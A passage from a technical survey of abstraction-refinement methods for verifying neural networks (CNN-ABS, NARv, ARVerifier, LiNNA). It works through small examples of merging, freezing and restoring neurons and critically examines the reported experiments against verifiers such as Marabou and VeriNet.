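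CNN-ABS cuts the network at the deepest layer that has no fully connected layer before it. If a fully connected layer came before the cut, each reconnected neuron would depend on all of that layer, and through it on nearly everything earlier. Cutting at this point removes as much of the network as possible while keeping refinement gradual.

The number of ReLUs added by reconnecting neurons depends on the neurons' positions as well as how many there are. A block of 5 × 5 neurons in the second layer takes input from a block of 7 × 7 = 49 neurons in the first, which gives an abstract network with 114 ReLUs. If the 25 neurons are scattered so that their windows don't overlap, they take input from 225 neurons, and the abstract network has 290 ReLUs. Restoring neighbouring neurons together therefore keeps the network smaller, regardless of what those neurons detect.

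A deep cut also has a drawback, because the bounds must cover everything the earlier layers can output and usually become looser with depth. The program makes the coarsest cut its rule allows, much as CEGAR-NN merges to saturation, and relies on the first query taking little enough computation to be worth trying.

### Five ways to score a neuron

Ostrovsky and colleagues proposed five ways to score a neuron's importance, and the program reconnects the highest-scoring neurons first. In the formulas, v(x) is the value of neuron v on image x, D is a set of sample images, D_c is the set of samples of class c, and x₀ is the image whose robustness is being checked. The formulas give each idea in its simplest form, and the program's definitions may differ in detail.

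**Centered** uses only the neuron's position in the layer:

s(v) = −(distance of v from the centre of the layer).

Photographs and scanned digits usually have their subject in the middle, so the neurons at the edges mostly see background.

**All Samples** uses the neuron's average value over all the sample images:

s(v) = (1/|D|) · Σ v(x), summed over x in D.

A neuron that is usually close to zero passes little on to the next layer, so the program can leave it free for longer.

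**Sample Rank** looks at the image in the query:

s(v) = v(x₀).

A robustness query concerns only images close to x₀, and a neuron that matters for other images may be irrelevant near this one.

**Single Class** averages over the samples that share the class c of x₀:

s(v) = (1/|D_c|) · Σ v(x), summed over x in D_c.

This keeps the focus on the relevant digit, but depends less on the quirks of one image.

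**Majority Class Vote** first ranks the neurons separately for each class, then counts how often each neuron comes near the top:

s(v) = number of classes c for which v is among the k most active neurons.

Averaging over everything lets one class with very large values decide the order, whereas a vote gives every class the same weight.

The five scores can disagree. Suppose that x₀ is a handwritten 7 with an unusual crossbar, that the ten digits are equally common in the samples, and that the layer has three neurons:

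| Neuron | Value on x₀ | Average on 7s | Average on each other digit | Average on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

Sample Rank restores c first, because c responds to the crossbar. Single Class restores a, which responds to ordinary 7s. All Samples restores b, and Majority Class Vote with k = 1 does too, because b comes first for nine of the ten digits.

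In CNN-ABS, a spurious counterexample triggers refinement, but none of these scores uses it to choose which neurons to restore. The choice depends on the neurons' positions or on ordinary images. The method of Pulina and Tacchella also used counterexamples only to trigger refinement, whereas CEGAR-NN's score compares the original and abstract networks on the counterexample.

A neuron's value is also an imperfect measure of how much freeing it can change the output. If a neuron feeds the output directly with weight w and has bounds l and u, freeing it can shift the output by at most |w|·(u − l). With the same weight, a neuron that varies between 0 and 1 can therefore shift the output five times as much as one that stays between 4.9 and 5.1, even though its value is lower. The program already has the bounds from its second step and the weights from the network, so a score based on both would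 have been easy to compute.

### The test against a random order

Ostrovsky and colleagues ran each score on the same 100 MNIST queries and added a random order as a control.

| Order of restoring neurons | Queries solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Centered | 75 |
| All Samples | 75 |
| Sample Rank | 75 |
| Single Class | 77 |
| Majority Class Vote | 75 |
| Random | 73 |

All five scores did slightly better than the random order. Single Class had the largest lead, at four queries, but even that could easily be luck. The evidence for Single Class is strongest if the two orders gave different results on only four queries, with Single Class doing better on all of them. Even then, if each of those queries was equally likely to go either way, one of the two orders would do better on all four about one time in eight. Single Class is also the best of five candidates, and the best of several similar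 candidates tends to look good by chance.

All five scores beat the random control, but this adds less support than it seems to because they ran on the same queries and were compared with the same random result. If the random order was unlucky on just one or two queries, all five would come out ahead of it.

The random order left 27 queries unsolved. A very good order might have solved many of them, but the best of the five scores solved only four more queries in total than the random order did. The differences among these five scores hardly matter on these queries, though a different kind of score, such as one that uses the bounds and the outgoing weights, might do better.

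### The 2022 comparison with Marabou

In the main experiment, Ostrovsky and colleagues compared CNN-ABS, using Marabou as its backend, with Marabou alone on the original networks. CNN-ABS solved 573 of 900 queries, and Marabou alone solved 506. On the queries that both solved, CNN-ABS took 84.3% of Marabou's time on average, and its median time was 75.4% of Marabou's.

These gains are modest compared with CEGAR-NN's best results on ACAS Xu, but they are more even. CEGAR-NN was faster on robustness queries but solved fewer of them than Marabou, whereas CNN-ABS was faster and solved 67 more. The average time improved less than the median. Slow queries dominate an average, so CNN-ABS probably saved proportionally less time on the harder ones.

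Ostrovsky and colleagues presented the paper in October 2022 at ATVA, a conference on automated verification. The published version is six pages long, and its abstract gives the same average reduction in run time, 15.7%.

The more informative result is how far CNN-ABS had to refine before it reached an answer:

| Where CNN-ABS found the answer | Queries | Share of the 573 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Initial bound computation | 147 | 26% |
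| Abstract network with the whole layer free | 358 | 62% |
| Abstract network after partial refinement | 22 | 4% |
| Full original network | 46 | 8% |

The program solved 505 of the 573 queries, or 88%, before reconnecting any neurons, so the importance scores couldn't have affected those results. Another 46 queries needed the whole layer restored, and a different order could at most have saved time by finding a stopping point earlier. Partial refinement, the stage the five scores were designed for, solved the remaining 22. If the 100 queries used to test the scores had a similar mix, only a few ended at this stage, so it isn't surprising that a random order did almost as well.

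The table leaves out the 327 queries that CNN-ABS didn't solve. Some may have run out of time partway through refinement, and a better order might have let CNN-ABS solve them. For others, the first query or the full network was probably too hard, and no order would have helped. Reporting how far each unsolved query got would distinguish these cases.

The breakdown also weakens the argument about sparse wiring. That argument concerns partial refinement, where reconnecting a neuron brings back few others. When the whole layer is free, nothing before the cut remains, so it doesn't matter whether the deleted edges were sparse or dense. CNN-ABS found most of its answers at that stage or earlier. Cutting off the front of a fully connected network might therefore work well too, if the bounds at the cut are tight enough and the program switches straight to the original network when the first query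 fails.

### Proving a property and finding a violation

CNN-ABS returned SAT for 47 queries and UNSAT for the other 526, so the experiment mostly measures how well CNN-ABS proves properties. At least one of the two tools returned SAT for 49 queries, so Marabou alone found two violations that CNN-ABS missed.

Abstraction can be expected to help less with SAT queries. If a violating image exists, every abstract network also has an unwanted output, so the backend can never resolve the query by returning UNSAT. The program has to find an image that violates the property. While the whole layer is free, the pixels have no influence on the abstract output. The backend can report which values of the free neurons lead to an unwanted output, but not which image, if any, would produce those values, so any image it returns with them is a guess. The output depends on the pixels again only when neurons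 are reconnected.

For UNSAT queries, one successful proof on a coarse network is enough to end the loop. At most 46 of the 526 UNSAT answers came from the full network, so at least 480 came from the bounds or from an abstract network. For SAT queries, a quick search for violating images before the first round would probably save more time than a clever refinement order.

### Better bounds instead of a better order

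CNN-ABS computes bounds before it cuts off a layer, so the cut played no part in settling the 147 queries that the initial bounds settled. Any verifier with equally good bounds would settle them without abstraction. The next 358 queries also depended on the bounds, because when the whole layer is free, the bounds are the only information left about the earlier layers. Tighter bounds could therefore affect far more queries than a better importance score.

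Ostrovsky and colleagues worked on this too, by tightening the bounds for max-pooling. A small case shows how much there is to gain. Let m = max(a, b), with a in [0, 4] and b in [0, 1]. The simplest upper bound is the constant 4. A linear bound is

m ≤ 1 + 3a/4,

which equals 1 at a = 0 and 4 at a = 4, and is never below the maximum in between. Suppose that the next layer computes m − a. The constant bound allows this to reach 4, because it treats m and a as independent. The linear bound gives 1 − a/4, which is at most 1, and 1 is the true maximum. As in the two-neuron example, the improvement comes from keeping track of how two values move together.

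Chang and Wu (2024) later rewrote max-pooling as a series of ReLUs, so that linear relaxations made for ReLU networks apply to it. For two numbers, max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). They report state-of-the-art precision for max-pooling networks with much less computation.

The 2022 comparison also depends on the version of Marabou used. *Marabou 2.0* reports a query on which the 2024 version found a violation in 13.2 seconds, while an earlier build stopped without an answer after an hour. On another query, the earlier build succeeded and the 2024 version ran out of time. A faster backend speeds up both sides of the comparison, so the experiment would have to be rerun to find out whether CNN-ABS still solves 67 more queries with current versions.

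## NARv and ARVerifier: scoring what to remove and what to restore

NARv and ARVerifier use one score to choose which neurons to remove before the first query and another to choose what to restore after a spurious counterexample. CNN-ABS uses importance scores only to choose which neurons to restore, and it always cuts a network at the same kind of layer. NARv and ARVerifier both start from CEGAR-NN's idea of merging neurons that have the same effect on the output. Liu and colleagues released NARv as a preprint in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024. A different group presented ARVerifier in 2025.

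### Merging a neuron or freezing it

NARv labels every hidden neuron inc or dec, depending on whether raising or lowering its value increases the output. It can then remove a neuron in two ways. *Merge* uses CEGAR-NN's rule, extended to biases. *Freeze* replaces an inc neuron with a constant equal to its upper bound, or a dec neuron with one equal to its lower bound. These bounds hold for every input the query allows, so freezing can only raise an inc neuron's value or lower a dec neuron's. Neither change can lower the output, so the frozen network is an over-approximation.

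If a frozen neuron has the constant value b and feeds a neuron q with weight w, the program adds w·b to q's bias and deletes the frozen neuron. This leaves the output unchanged.

Liu and colleagues compare the two operations on a small network whose hidden neurons are all inc:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1),  v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2),  v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂),

y = 2v₁ + v₂ + v₃.

For the input (1, 1) the hidden values are 1, 3 and 0, so the output is 5. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives

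y = 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2) + v₃,

which is 15 at the same input. If v₁ lies between 0 and 2, freezing it at 2 gives

y = v₂ + v₃ + 4,

which is 7. Merging does badly here because the merged neuron takes the weight 4 from v₂ and the weight −1 from v₁, and so grows much faster than either of them.

The range [0, 2] is exact if both inputs lie between 0 and 1. In that case the original network's maximum output is 12, at (1, 0). The frozen network has the same maximum, while the merged one reaches 20.

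Freezing has its own weakness, because a constant doesn't depend on the input. If a program freezes the whole last hidden layer, the output bound is the same one that interval arithmetic would give. In the earlier two-neuron example of interval arithmetic, that bound is 5, although the true maximum is 3.

### How NARv chooses what to remove

NARv estimates the importance of a neuron by the midpoint of its bounds:

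V(v) = (lb(v) + ub(v))/2.

The program picks the neuron with the smallest V, on the grounds that it contributes least to the output. It then estimates how much accuracy each possible operation would lose. For freezing v at the constant b̄, the loss is

L_freeze(v) = |b̄ − V(v)|.

For merging j and k into a new neuron t, it is

L_merge(j, k) = R(j, t)·V(j) + R(k, t)·V(k),

where R(j, t) = Σₚ |w̄(p, t) − w(p, j)| / Σₚ |w(p, j)|

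is the relative change in the neuron's incoming weights. The program finds the merging partner with the smallest loss, and freezes the neuron instead if that loss is smaller still. It repeats this until the abstract network violates the property at one of a set of sample inputs, which is the stopping rule of CEGAR-NN's indicator-guided abstraction.

In the freezing formula, the constant is one end of the neuron's range and V is the midpoint, so the loss is half the width of the range. For an unstable neuron, whose lower bound is 0, the loss equals V.

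Liu and colleagues don't apply these formulas to their example, but it is easy to do. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the ranges are [0, 2] for v₁, [0, 6] for v₂ and [0, 2] for v₃, so V is 1, 3 and 1. Suppose the program picks v₁. (It could also pick v₃, and would end up making the same choice.)

| Operation | Estimated loss | Output at (1, 1) | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 12 |
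| Freeze v₁ | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Merge v₁ and v₂ | 2.36 | 15 | 20 |
| Merge v₁ and v₃ | 0.75 | 9 | 15 |

NARv therefore merges v₁ with v₃, but freezing v₁ would have been more accurate both at this input and in the worst case. The formulas correctly rule out merging v₁ with v₂, but they rank the other two options in the wrong order, probably in part because they leave out the biases and the outgoing weights.

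Choosing the neuron by its midpoint can also lose more accuracy than necessary. NARv removes a neuron that varies between 0 and 1 before one that stays between 4.9 and 5.1, although by its own estimate freezing the second loses only a fifth as much accuracy. Comparing losses across all neurons would avoid this but require more comparisons.

Neurons that are inactive for every allowed input have V = 0, so they are removed first, and freezing them at 0 loses nothing. But the published pseudocode can mishandle them because it chooses merging when freezing and merging tie. For inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1) are both always 0, and the estimated loss of merging them is also 0. However, the merged neuron is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 at (1, 1). Checking freezing first would prevent this.

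### Why the order of undoing matters

NARv computes all neuron bounds once, on the original network, using the tool ReluVal. This saves time but may be unsound, because merging neurons in an early layer changes the values in later layers, where the original bounds may no longer hold.

Liu and colleagues prove that this is safe while the program is removing neurons. Any sequence of merges and freezes can be rearranged to do all the freezes first, from the last layer back to the first, and then all the merges, without changing the resulting network. In that order, every layer before a neuron is still intact when the program freezes it, so the original bounds apply.

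Undoing the steps is more delicate. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

a = ReLU(x),  b = ReLU(1 − x),  q = ReLU(a + b),

so that q is always 1. Suppose the program freezes q at 1 and merges a with b. The merged neuron is ReLU(x + 1), and its outgoing weight is 2. If the program now recovers q while a and b are still merged, q becomes 2(x + 1), which lies between 2 and 4. The refinement has replaced an exact value with a much worse one. If the program separates a and b first, q returns to 1.

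Undoing a merge too early can break soundness. Suppose one layer has neurons a and b and the next has c and d, with c = a, d = b and output 3c + d. A program merges a with b and then c with d, which leaves a single edge of weight 1 between the merged neurons and an outgoing weight of 4. To separate a from b, it needs two edges into the neuron formed from c and d, but the saved weights belong to edges into c and d, which no longer exist separately. If it gives each new edge half of the current weight, then for a = 1 and b = 0 the merged neuron has the value 1/2 and the output is 2, while the original output is 3. The new network is no longer an over-approximation, so an UNSAT answer on it does not imply UNSAT for the original.

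NARv prevents both problems with a *dependency graph*, which records which removal steps rely on which others. In effect it imposes two rules:

- The program can recover a frozen neuron only after it has undone every freeze and merge in the layers before it.
- The program can undo a merge only after it has undone any subsequent merge that used the resulting neuron, and any subsequent merge in the two neighbouring layers.

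Here "subsequent" refers to the rearranged sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that if the program follows the graph, each step turns the abstract network N̄ into a network N̄′ with N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x).

The rule for frozen neurons tightly restricts the order of restoration. In an ACAS Xu network, the program can restore a frozen neuron in the sixth hidden layer only after it has undone every removal in the first five. Much of this order is therefore fixed before the program has a counterexample, and it can use scores only to choose among the steps that the graph permits at that moment.

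The graph also rules out some steps that would be safe. If the program merges c with d before merging a with b, the edge between the two merged neurons has weight 2, and under the graph the program must separate a from b first. But it could safely separate c from d first, giving each of them an edge of weight 1 from the merged neuron ab. If ab has the value t, the output would fall from 8t to 4t and still be at least as large as the original network's output.

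This seems to conflict with the CEGAR-NN paper, in which Elboher and colleagues write that the order of merges doesn't matter. Their claim is about merging several neurons into one group whose incoming edges come from neurons the program hasn't merged yet. It holds there because neither a maximum nor a sum depends on the order of its terms. The examples that need a dependency graph involve merges in neighbouring layers, where the order can change the weights.

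CEGAR-NN doesn't need the graph because it doesn't reverse individual steps. After each split, it recomputes the abstract weights from the original network and the current groups. In the example above, separating a from b gives each an edge of weight 1, so the output for a = 1 and b = 0 is 4, which is above 3. Rebuilding the network this way keeps it sound, but a split can then raise the abstract output at some inputs, as the section on CEGAR-NN showed. NARv prevents this, which leaves it with fewer steps to choose from.

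### Ranking the permitted steps

NARv ranks the permitted steps with a *profit function*, which estimates how much accuracy each would regain on the spurious counterexample x. For a merged neuron v̄ that stands for the original neurons v⁽¹⁾, v⁽²⁾ and so on, the profit of undoing the merge is

|Σₖ v⁽ᵏ⁾(x) − v̄(x)|.

For a neuron v frozen at b̄, the profit of recovering it is

|v(x) − b̄|.

The program undoes the step with the highest profit, repeats this until x no longer violates the property on the abstract network, and only then calls the backend again. CEGAR-NN calls the backend after every split, so NARv probably needs far fewer queries.

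The freezing formula sensibly measures how far the constant is from the neuron's true value on x. The merging formula is harder to justify because it compares the merged neuron with the *sum* of the original values, although the merged neuron replaces each original neuron separately. For example, two identical neurons with the value 2 merge without error, but the formula gives a profit of |4 − 2| = 2.

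Like the loss formulas, the profit formula ignores outgoing weights, as the preprint's example shows. At (1, 1), v₁ and v₂ have the values 1 and 3 and their merged neuron has the value 5, so the profit of separating them is |4 − 5| = 1. The profit of recovering v₁ after freezing it at 2 is also 1. The two repairs would therefore get the same score, even though the merge added 10 to the output and the freeze added only 2.

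### NARv with Marabou and Planet

Liu and colleagues tested NARv with two exact verifiers as backends, Marabou and Planet, and compared each combination with the same verifier alone. They used robustness queries on two fully connected networks. The MNIST network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network has six hidden layers of 100 neurons and classifies images from a standard collection of small colour pictures. For each distance δ, they ran 25 MNIST queries and 12 CIFAR-10 queries, with a limit of 10 hours per query. The table gives the number of queries solved and the average time.

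| Network and δ | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou | Planet alone | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25; 60 s | 25; 100 s | 25; 366 s | 25; 119 s |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 22; 7,085 s | 25; 972 s | 25; 1,182 s | 25; 260 s |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 15; 17,063 s | 25; 2,458 s | 25; 1,143 s | 25; 454 s |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 7; 28,465 s | 20; 8,057 s | 25; 1,276 s | 25; 586 s |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12; 8,824 s | 12; 1,582 s | 1; 34,642 s | 8; 12,682 s |
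| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 4; 28,516 s | 8; 12,545 s | 0; 36,000 s | 7; 19,097 s |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 0; 36,000 s | 7; 15,242 s | 0; 36,000 s | 3; 15,250 s |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 0; 36,000 s | 7; 15,201 s | 0; 36,000 s | 3; 21,187 s |

The largest savings were 86.3% for Marabou and 78.0% for Planet, both on MNIST with δ = 0.03. Across all 148 queries, NARv raised the number solved from 85 to 129 with Marabou and from 101 to 121 with Planet. These gains are much larger than CNN-ABS achieved. The one exception is the easiest set of queries, where NARv took 65% longer than Marabou alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help with very easy queries and suggest trying a faster, incomplete method on them first.

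The averages appear to count each timeout as the full 36,000 seconds, but the last two entries for NARv with Planet are too low for that. With 9 of 12 queries timing out, the average would be at least 27,000 seconds, yet the paper gives about 15,000 and 21,000. Either some runs stopped early without an answer or the table contains an error. The reported savings of 57.6% and 41.1% for these two rows are therefore doubtful, although the three extra queries solved in each row still count in NARv's favour.

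### NARv against CEGAR-NN

The comparison with CEGAR-NN used 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each δ, with Marabou as the backend for both systems and a one-hour limit. Liu and colleagues ran CEGAR-NN both with early stopping and with merging to saturation.

| δ | NARv | CEGAR-NN, stopping early | CEGAR-NN, saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888; 50 s | 892; 629 s | 884; 1,373 s |
| 0.02 | 881; 88 s | 815; 1,185 s | 731; 1,980 s |
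| 0.03 | 893; 105 s | 497; 2,331 s | 368; 2,836 s |
| 0.04 | 886; 169 s | 327; 2,742 s | 233; 3,035 s |

The claim that NARv is 11.6 to 26.6 times faster comes from the row for δ = 0.01, where CEGAR-NN took 12.6 times as long in one mode and 27.6 times as long in the other. The paper subtracts 1 from each ratio. The two ratios are the smallest and largest for any δ, so the range is a fair summary of the averages.

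The averages depend heavily on the time limit. If each timeout counts as a full hour, NARv's 12 unsolved queries at δ = 0.01 account for about 96% of its total time, and the 888 it solved averaged less than two seconds. CEGAR-NN took about 600 seconds per solved query when it stopped early, but solved four more queries than NARv. For larger δ, the number of queries solved is stronger evidence than the average times. At δ = 0.04, NARv solved 886 of 900, and CEGAR-NN solved at most 327.

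CEGAR-NN also did much worse here than in the 2020 experiments, where it solved 805 of 900 robustness queries with δ = 0.1, but those queries were easier in other ways and had a 20-hour limit. Saturation, usually the faster mode in 2020, was slower on average here and solved fewer queries for every δ, possibly because it needs many rounds and the 2020 times counted only Marabou's own work. Starting as coarsely as possible doesn't seem to help in all cases.

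NARv's final networks had between 210 and 271 hidden neurons on average, fewer than the original's 300. CEGAR-NN's had between 684 and 887. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to CEGAR-NN's initial rewriting, which can enlarge the network more than NARv's does. NARv also adds freezing, uses bounds specific to the query, scores merges differently and restores several neurons per round. The experiment changes all of these at once, so it shows NARv is the better system but not how much the profit function contributes. Liu and colleagues didn't run NARv with a random restoration order.

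### ARVerifier's two scores

ARVerifier uses only merging. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, keep NARv's labels but choose neurons for merging by a *similarity* score with four ingredients. For two neurons j and k in layer i, Liu, Dong and colleagues define

NS(j, k) = IS·dᵢ / (SVD·WD),

where

- IS is the length of the overlap between the two neurons' ranges, divided by the length of the smallest interval that contains both;
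- SVD = Σₓ |vⱼ(x) − vₖ(x)|, summed over a set of sample inputs;
- WD = Σₚ |w(p, j) − w(p, k)|, the total difference between their incoming weights;
- dᵢ is a depth factor, apparently 2ⁱ, that makes the program prefer merges close to the output.

The depth factor accounts for how errors in early layers pass through more layers and can grow along the way. Merging near the output first also leaves fewer bounds to recompute.

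On NARv's small example, with (1, 1) as the only sample, the score is 0.5·dᵢ for v₁ and v₃ and less than 0.04·dᵢ for each of the other two pairs. CEGAR-NN's rule, which uses only the largest difference between incoming weights, selects the same pair, so the simplest score is enough here, though the more elaborate ones can still matter on real networks. The new formula needs a special case for neurons that have the same value on every sample, because SVD is then zero.

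The sample inputs come from *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a standard attack on neural networks. It starts at a random allowed input and repeatedly moves in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, without leaving the allowed range. Inputs collected along the way tend to lie closer to a violation than random ones, so testing them reveals sooner that the abstract network has become too coarse. Merging stops when the abstract network violates the property at one of these inputs.

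After a spurious counterexample x, the program separates the neuron v with the highest priority from its merged neuron v̄:

R(v, v̄) = Σₚ |v̄ₚ(x)·(w̄(p, v̄) − w(p, v))| × Σ_q |w̄(v̄, q) − w(v, q)| × 1/dᵢ.

The first sum measures how much the changed incoming weights affect the neuron on this counterexample. The second includes outgoing weights, which the refinement scores of CEGAR-NN and NARv omit. Dividing by dᵢ gives neurons in earlier layers higher priority. If dᵢ is 2ⁱ, a neuron in the first of six hidden layers has 32 times the priority of an otherwise equal neuron in the last.

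However, the second sum unexpectedly leaves a neuron's own influence on the next layer out of its score. The outgoing weight of a merged neuron is the sum of the weights in its group, so subtracting v's own weight leaves the weights of the other neurons.

The three-neuron example from the section on CEGAR-NN shows the effect. At (1, 0), the neurons v₁, v₂ and v₃ have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. Lowering v₁'s outgoing weight from 5 to 0.1 means that v₁ hardly affects the output. With the other two weights still at 3 and 4, the original output is 20.1 and the merged output is 28.4.

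| Neuron split off | Priority (without the depth factor) | Abstract output after the split |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 × 7 = 21 | 28.1 |
| v₂ | 0 × 4.1 = 0 | 20.2 |
| v₃ | 2 × 3.1 = 6.2 | 20.4 |

ARVerifier would split off v₁, which removes almost none of the error, while either of the other splits would remove nearly all of it. With the original weight of 5, v₁ would have the same priority of 21.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also drop the dependency graph, which they criticise for limiting the choice of refinement steps. They state that each refinement gives N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x), but they don't restrict the order of splits to guarantee it. Preferring to merge deep layers first makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the program rebuilds the network from its groups, as CEGAR-NN does, its answers remain sound and only the second inequality may fail.

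### What ARVerifier adds to its backends

The 2025 experiments used three backends: Marabou and two faster verifiers, VeriNet and α,β-CROWN, which rely on tight bounds for the neurons. The 336 queries, each with a 30-minute limit, were 186 ACAS Xu safety properties and 150 robustness queries on MNIST networks with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons. ARVerifier reduced the total time by 11.61% for α,β-CROWN, 18.70% for VeriNet and 12.20% for Marabou.

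These totals include the timeouts. The last two columns below show the time left after subtracting 30 minutes for each unsolved query.

| Backend | Solved alone | Solved with ARVerifier | Total time alone | Total time with ARVerifier | Without timeouts, alone | Without timeouts, with ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 316 | 323 | 39,399 s | 34,826 s | 3,399 s | 11,426 s |
| VeriNet | 302 | 315 | 63,279 s | 51,445 s | 2,079 s | 13,645 s |
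| Marabou | 272 | 288 | 153,893 s | 135,125 s | 38,693 s | 48,725 s |

ARVerifier saved time only on queries that would otherwise have timed out. On the rest, it increased the time for every backend, more than sixfold for VeriNet. Part of the increase comes from solving extra, harder queries, but the easy ones also became slower. On the smallest MNIST network with δ = 0.02, VeriNet took 0.15 seconds per query on its own and 3.21 seconds with ARVerifier.

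This suggests running a fast backend on the original network first and using abstraction only for queries it doesn't solve quickly. α,β-CROWN averaged about 11 seconds on the queries it solved alone, so a short first attempt would solve most of those. On the hardest set, the six-layer network with δ = 0.05, ARVerifier raised the number solved from 12 to 16 of 25 with α,β-CROWN and from 10 to 15 with VeriNet. These gains are useful, but they were measured on a small set of images.

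It is less clear that they come from smaller networks. After the initial merging, ARVerifier's networks had on average 267 hidden neurons for ACAS Xu, compared with 300 in the original, and 1,484 for the six-layer MNIST network with δ = 0.02, compared with 1,536. For the two-layer network with the same δ, the abstract version was larger than the original, with 560 neurons compared with 512.

Liu, Dong and colleagues separately tested only the choice of sample inputs, not the restoration priority. With VeriNet as the backend, PGD samples gave shorter run times than random samples for most queries on the two larger MNIST networks. The samples affect the similarity score, but they mainly determine when merging stops, so this result is mostly evidence about how coarse the first abstract network should be.

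### Do the two comparisons agree?

Liu, Dong and colleagues also ran NARv and CEGAR-NN on the same 336 queries, with VeriNet as the backend for all three systems. They report that ARVerifier improved on NARv's time by 26.64% and on CEGAR-NN's by 46.87%. (The paper's introduction assigns these figures to the wrong systems, but its abstract and results agree with the measured times.) The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the NARv figure divides the time saved by ARVerifier's own time, while the CEGAR-NN figure divides it by CEGAR-NN's. As a share of NARv's time, the saving is 21.0%.

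| System, with VeriNet | Queries solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| ARVerifier | 315 | 51,445 s |
| NARv | 306 | 65,152 s |
| CEGAR-NN | 301 | 96,826 s |
| VeriNet alone | 302 | 63,279 s |

Both papers find that NARv is faster than CEGAR-NN, but by very different margins. In the 2022 results, which come from robustness queries and a slower backend, CEGAR-NN took 12.6 to 27.6 times as long as NARv. In the 2025 totals it took only 1.5 times as long. Timeouts explain part of the difference, because a query that neither system solves in time adds 30 minutes to each total and brings the ratio closer to 1. On ACAS Xu, where both systems solved every query, CEGAR-NN took 8.6 times as long. On the six-layer MNIST network with δ = 0.02, CEGAR-NN was slightly faster than NARv, at 315 seconds per query against 350.

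The last row of the table matters more for deciding whether to use these systems. VeriNet alone was slightly faster in total than NARv with VeriNet, which solved only four more queries. CEGAR-NN took one and a half times as long as VeriNet alone and solved one fewer query. The large savings that NARv achieved with Marabou and Planet in 2022 had almost disappeared with a faster backend.

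## LiNNA: three rules for choosing which neurons to restore

CEGAR-NN, NARv and ARVerifier each use a formula to estimate how much a repair would help, and the small examples in the previous sections show that these estimates can rank the wrong neuron first. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) compares two rules of this kind with a third that tries every possible repair and measures the result. The paper's tool, LiNNA (Linear Neural Network Abstraction), also removes neurons in a new way. Its reduced networks aren't over-approximations, so the comparison measures how closely a small network imitates a larger one, rather than how quickly a verifier answers queries.

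### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Merging works well only if two neurons are similar. LiNNA instead replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of several other neurons in the same layer. It runs sample images, usually taken from the training data, through the network and records the values vᵢ of every neuron i. It then chooses a set of neurons to keep, called the *basis*. For each removed neuron i, it looks for coefficients αᵢⱼ that bring Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, taken over the basis neurons j, as close as possible to vᵢ on the samples.

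The software page by Chau, Mohr and Křetínský for *LiNNA* (2023) gives an example with three neurons and three samples:

a = (3, 0, 1),  b = (1, 1, 1),  c = (5, 2, 3).

No two of these lists are close, but c = a + 2b. The program can therefore remove c if it passes c's outgoing weights on to a and b in the same proportions. In general, the weight from a basis neuron j to a neuron q in the next layer becomes

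w̄(j, q) = w(j, q) + αᵢⱼ·w(i, q).

Suppose the output is y = 2a − b + c. The weight of a becomes 2 + 1·1 = 3 and the weight of b becomes −1 + 2·1 = 1, so the reduced network computes y = 3a + b. Both networks output 10, 1 and 4 on the three samples.

Real neurons rarely fit this well. If c had the value 4 on the third sample, no combination of a and b would match it exactly, and the best coefficients would depend on how one measures the error. Linear programming minimises the sum of the absolute errors. It would keep the coefficients 1 and 2, with an error of 1 on the third sample and none on the others. Orthogonal projection minimises the sum of the squared errors. Its coefficients would be 0.93 and 2.43, with errors of 0.21, 0.43 and 0.64. Projection has the advantage of a direct formula,

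αᵢ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀvᵢ,

where each column of A lists one basis neuron's values.

Chau and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing the basis. The greedy method repeatedly removes whichever neuron the remaining ones can best reproduce. The variance method keeps the neurons whose values vary most across the samples. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, the greedy method took 47 seconds on average with projection and 5,130 seconds with linear programming. The variance method with projection took about 1.5 seconds and was only slightly less accurate, so Chau and colleagues recommend it.

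Neurons that hardly vary are among the first this method removes. This is reasonable, but the replacement formula has no constant term, so the remaining neurons have to add up to the removed neuron's nearly constant value on every image. When NARv freezes a neuron, it avoids this problem by adding the constant to the next layer's biases, and LiNNA could do the same.

### Judging neurons by their weights or their values

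A *syntactic* method compares neurons by their weights and biases, and a *semantic* method compares the values they take on data. CEGAR-NN's rule for choosing which pairs to merge is syntactic, while DeepAbstract and the usual form of LiNNA are semantic.

The syntactic method in the LiNNA experiments comes from *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021). It groups neurons that have the same bias, activation function and total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, if two earlier neurons always have equal values, a neuron that weights them 1 and 3 computes the same thing as one that weights them 2 and 2. Merging such neurons leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

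Exact matches are rare in trained networks. *Safer AI via Exploiting the Structure of Learned Systems* (Mohr, 2025), a dissertation that includes the LiNNA work, reports that removing even one contributing neuron changed the function. Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, which allows differences up to δ and bounds their effect on the output, but reports no experiments. Chau and colleagues wrote their own implementation for the comparison.

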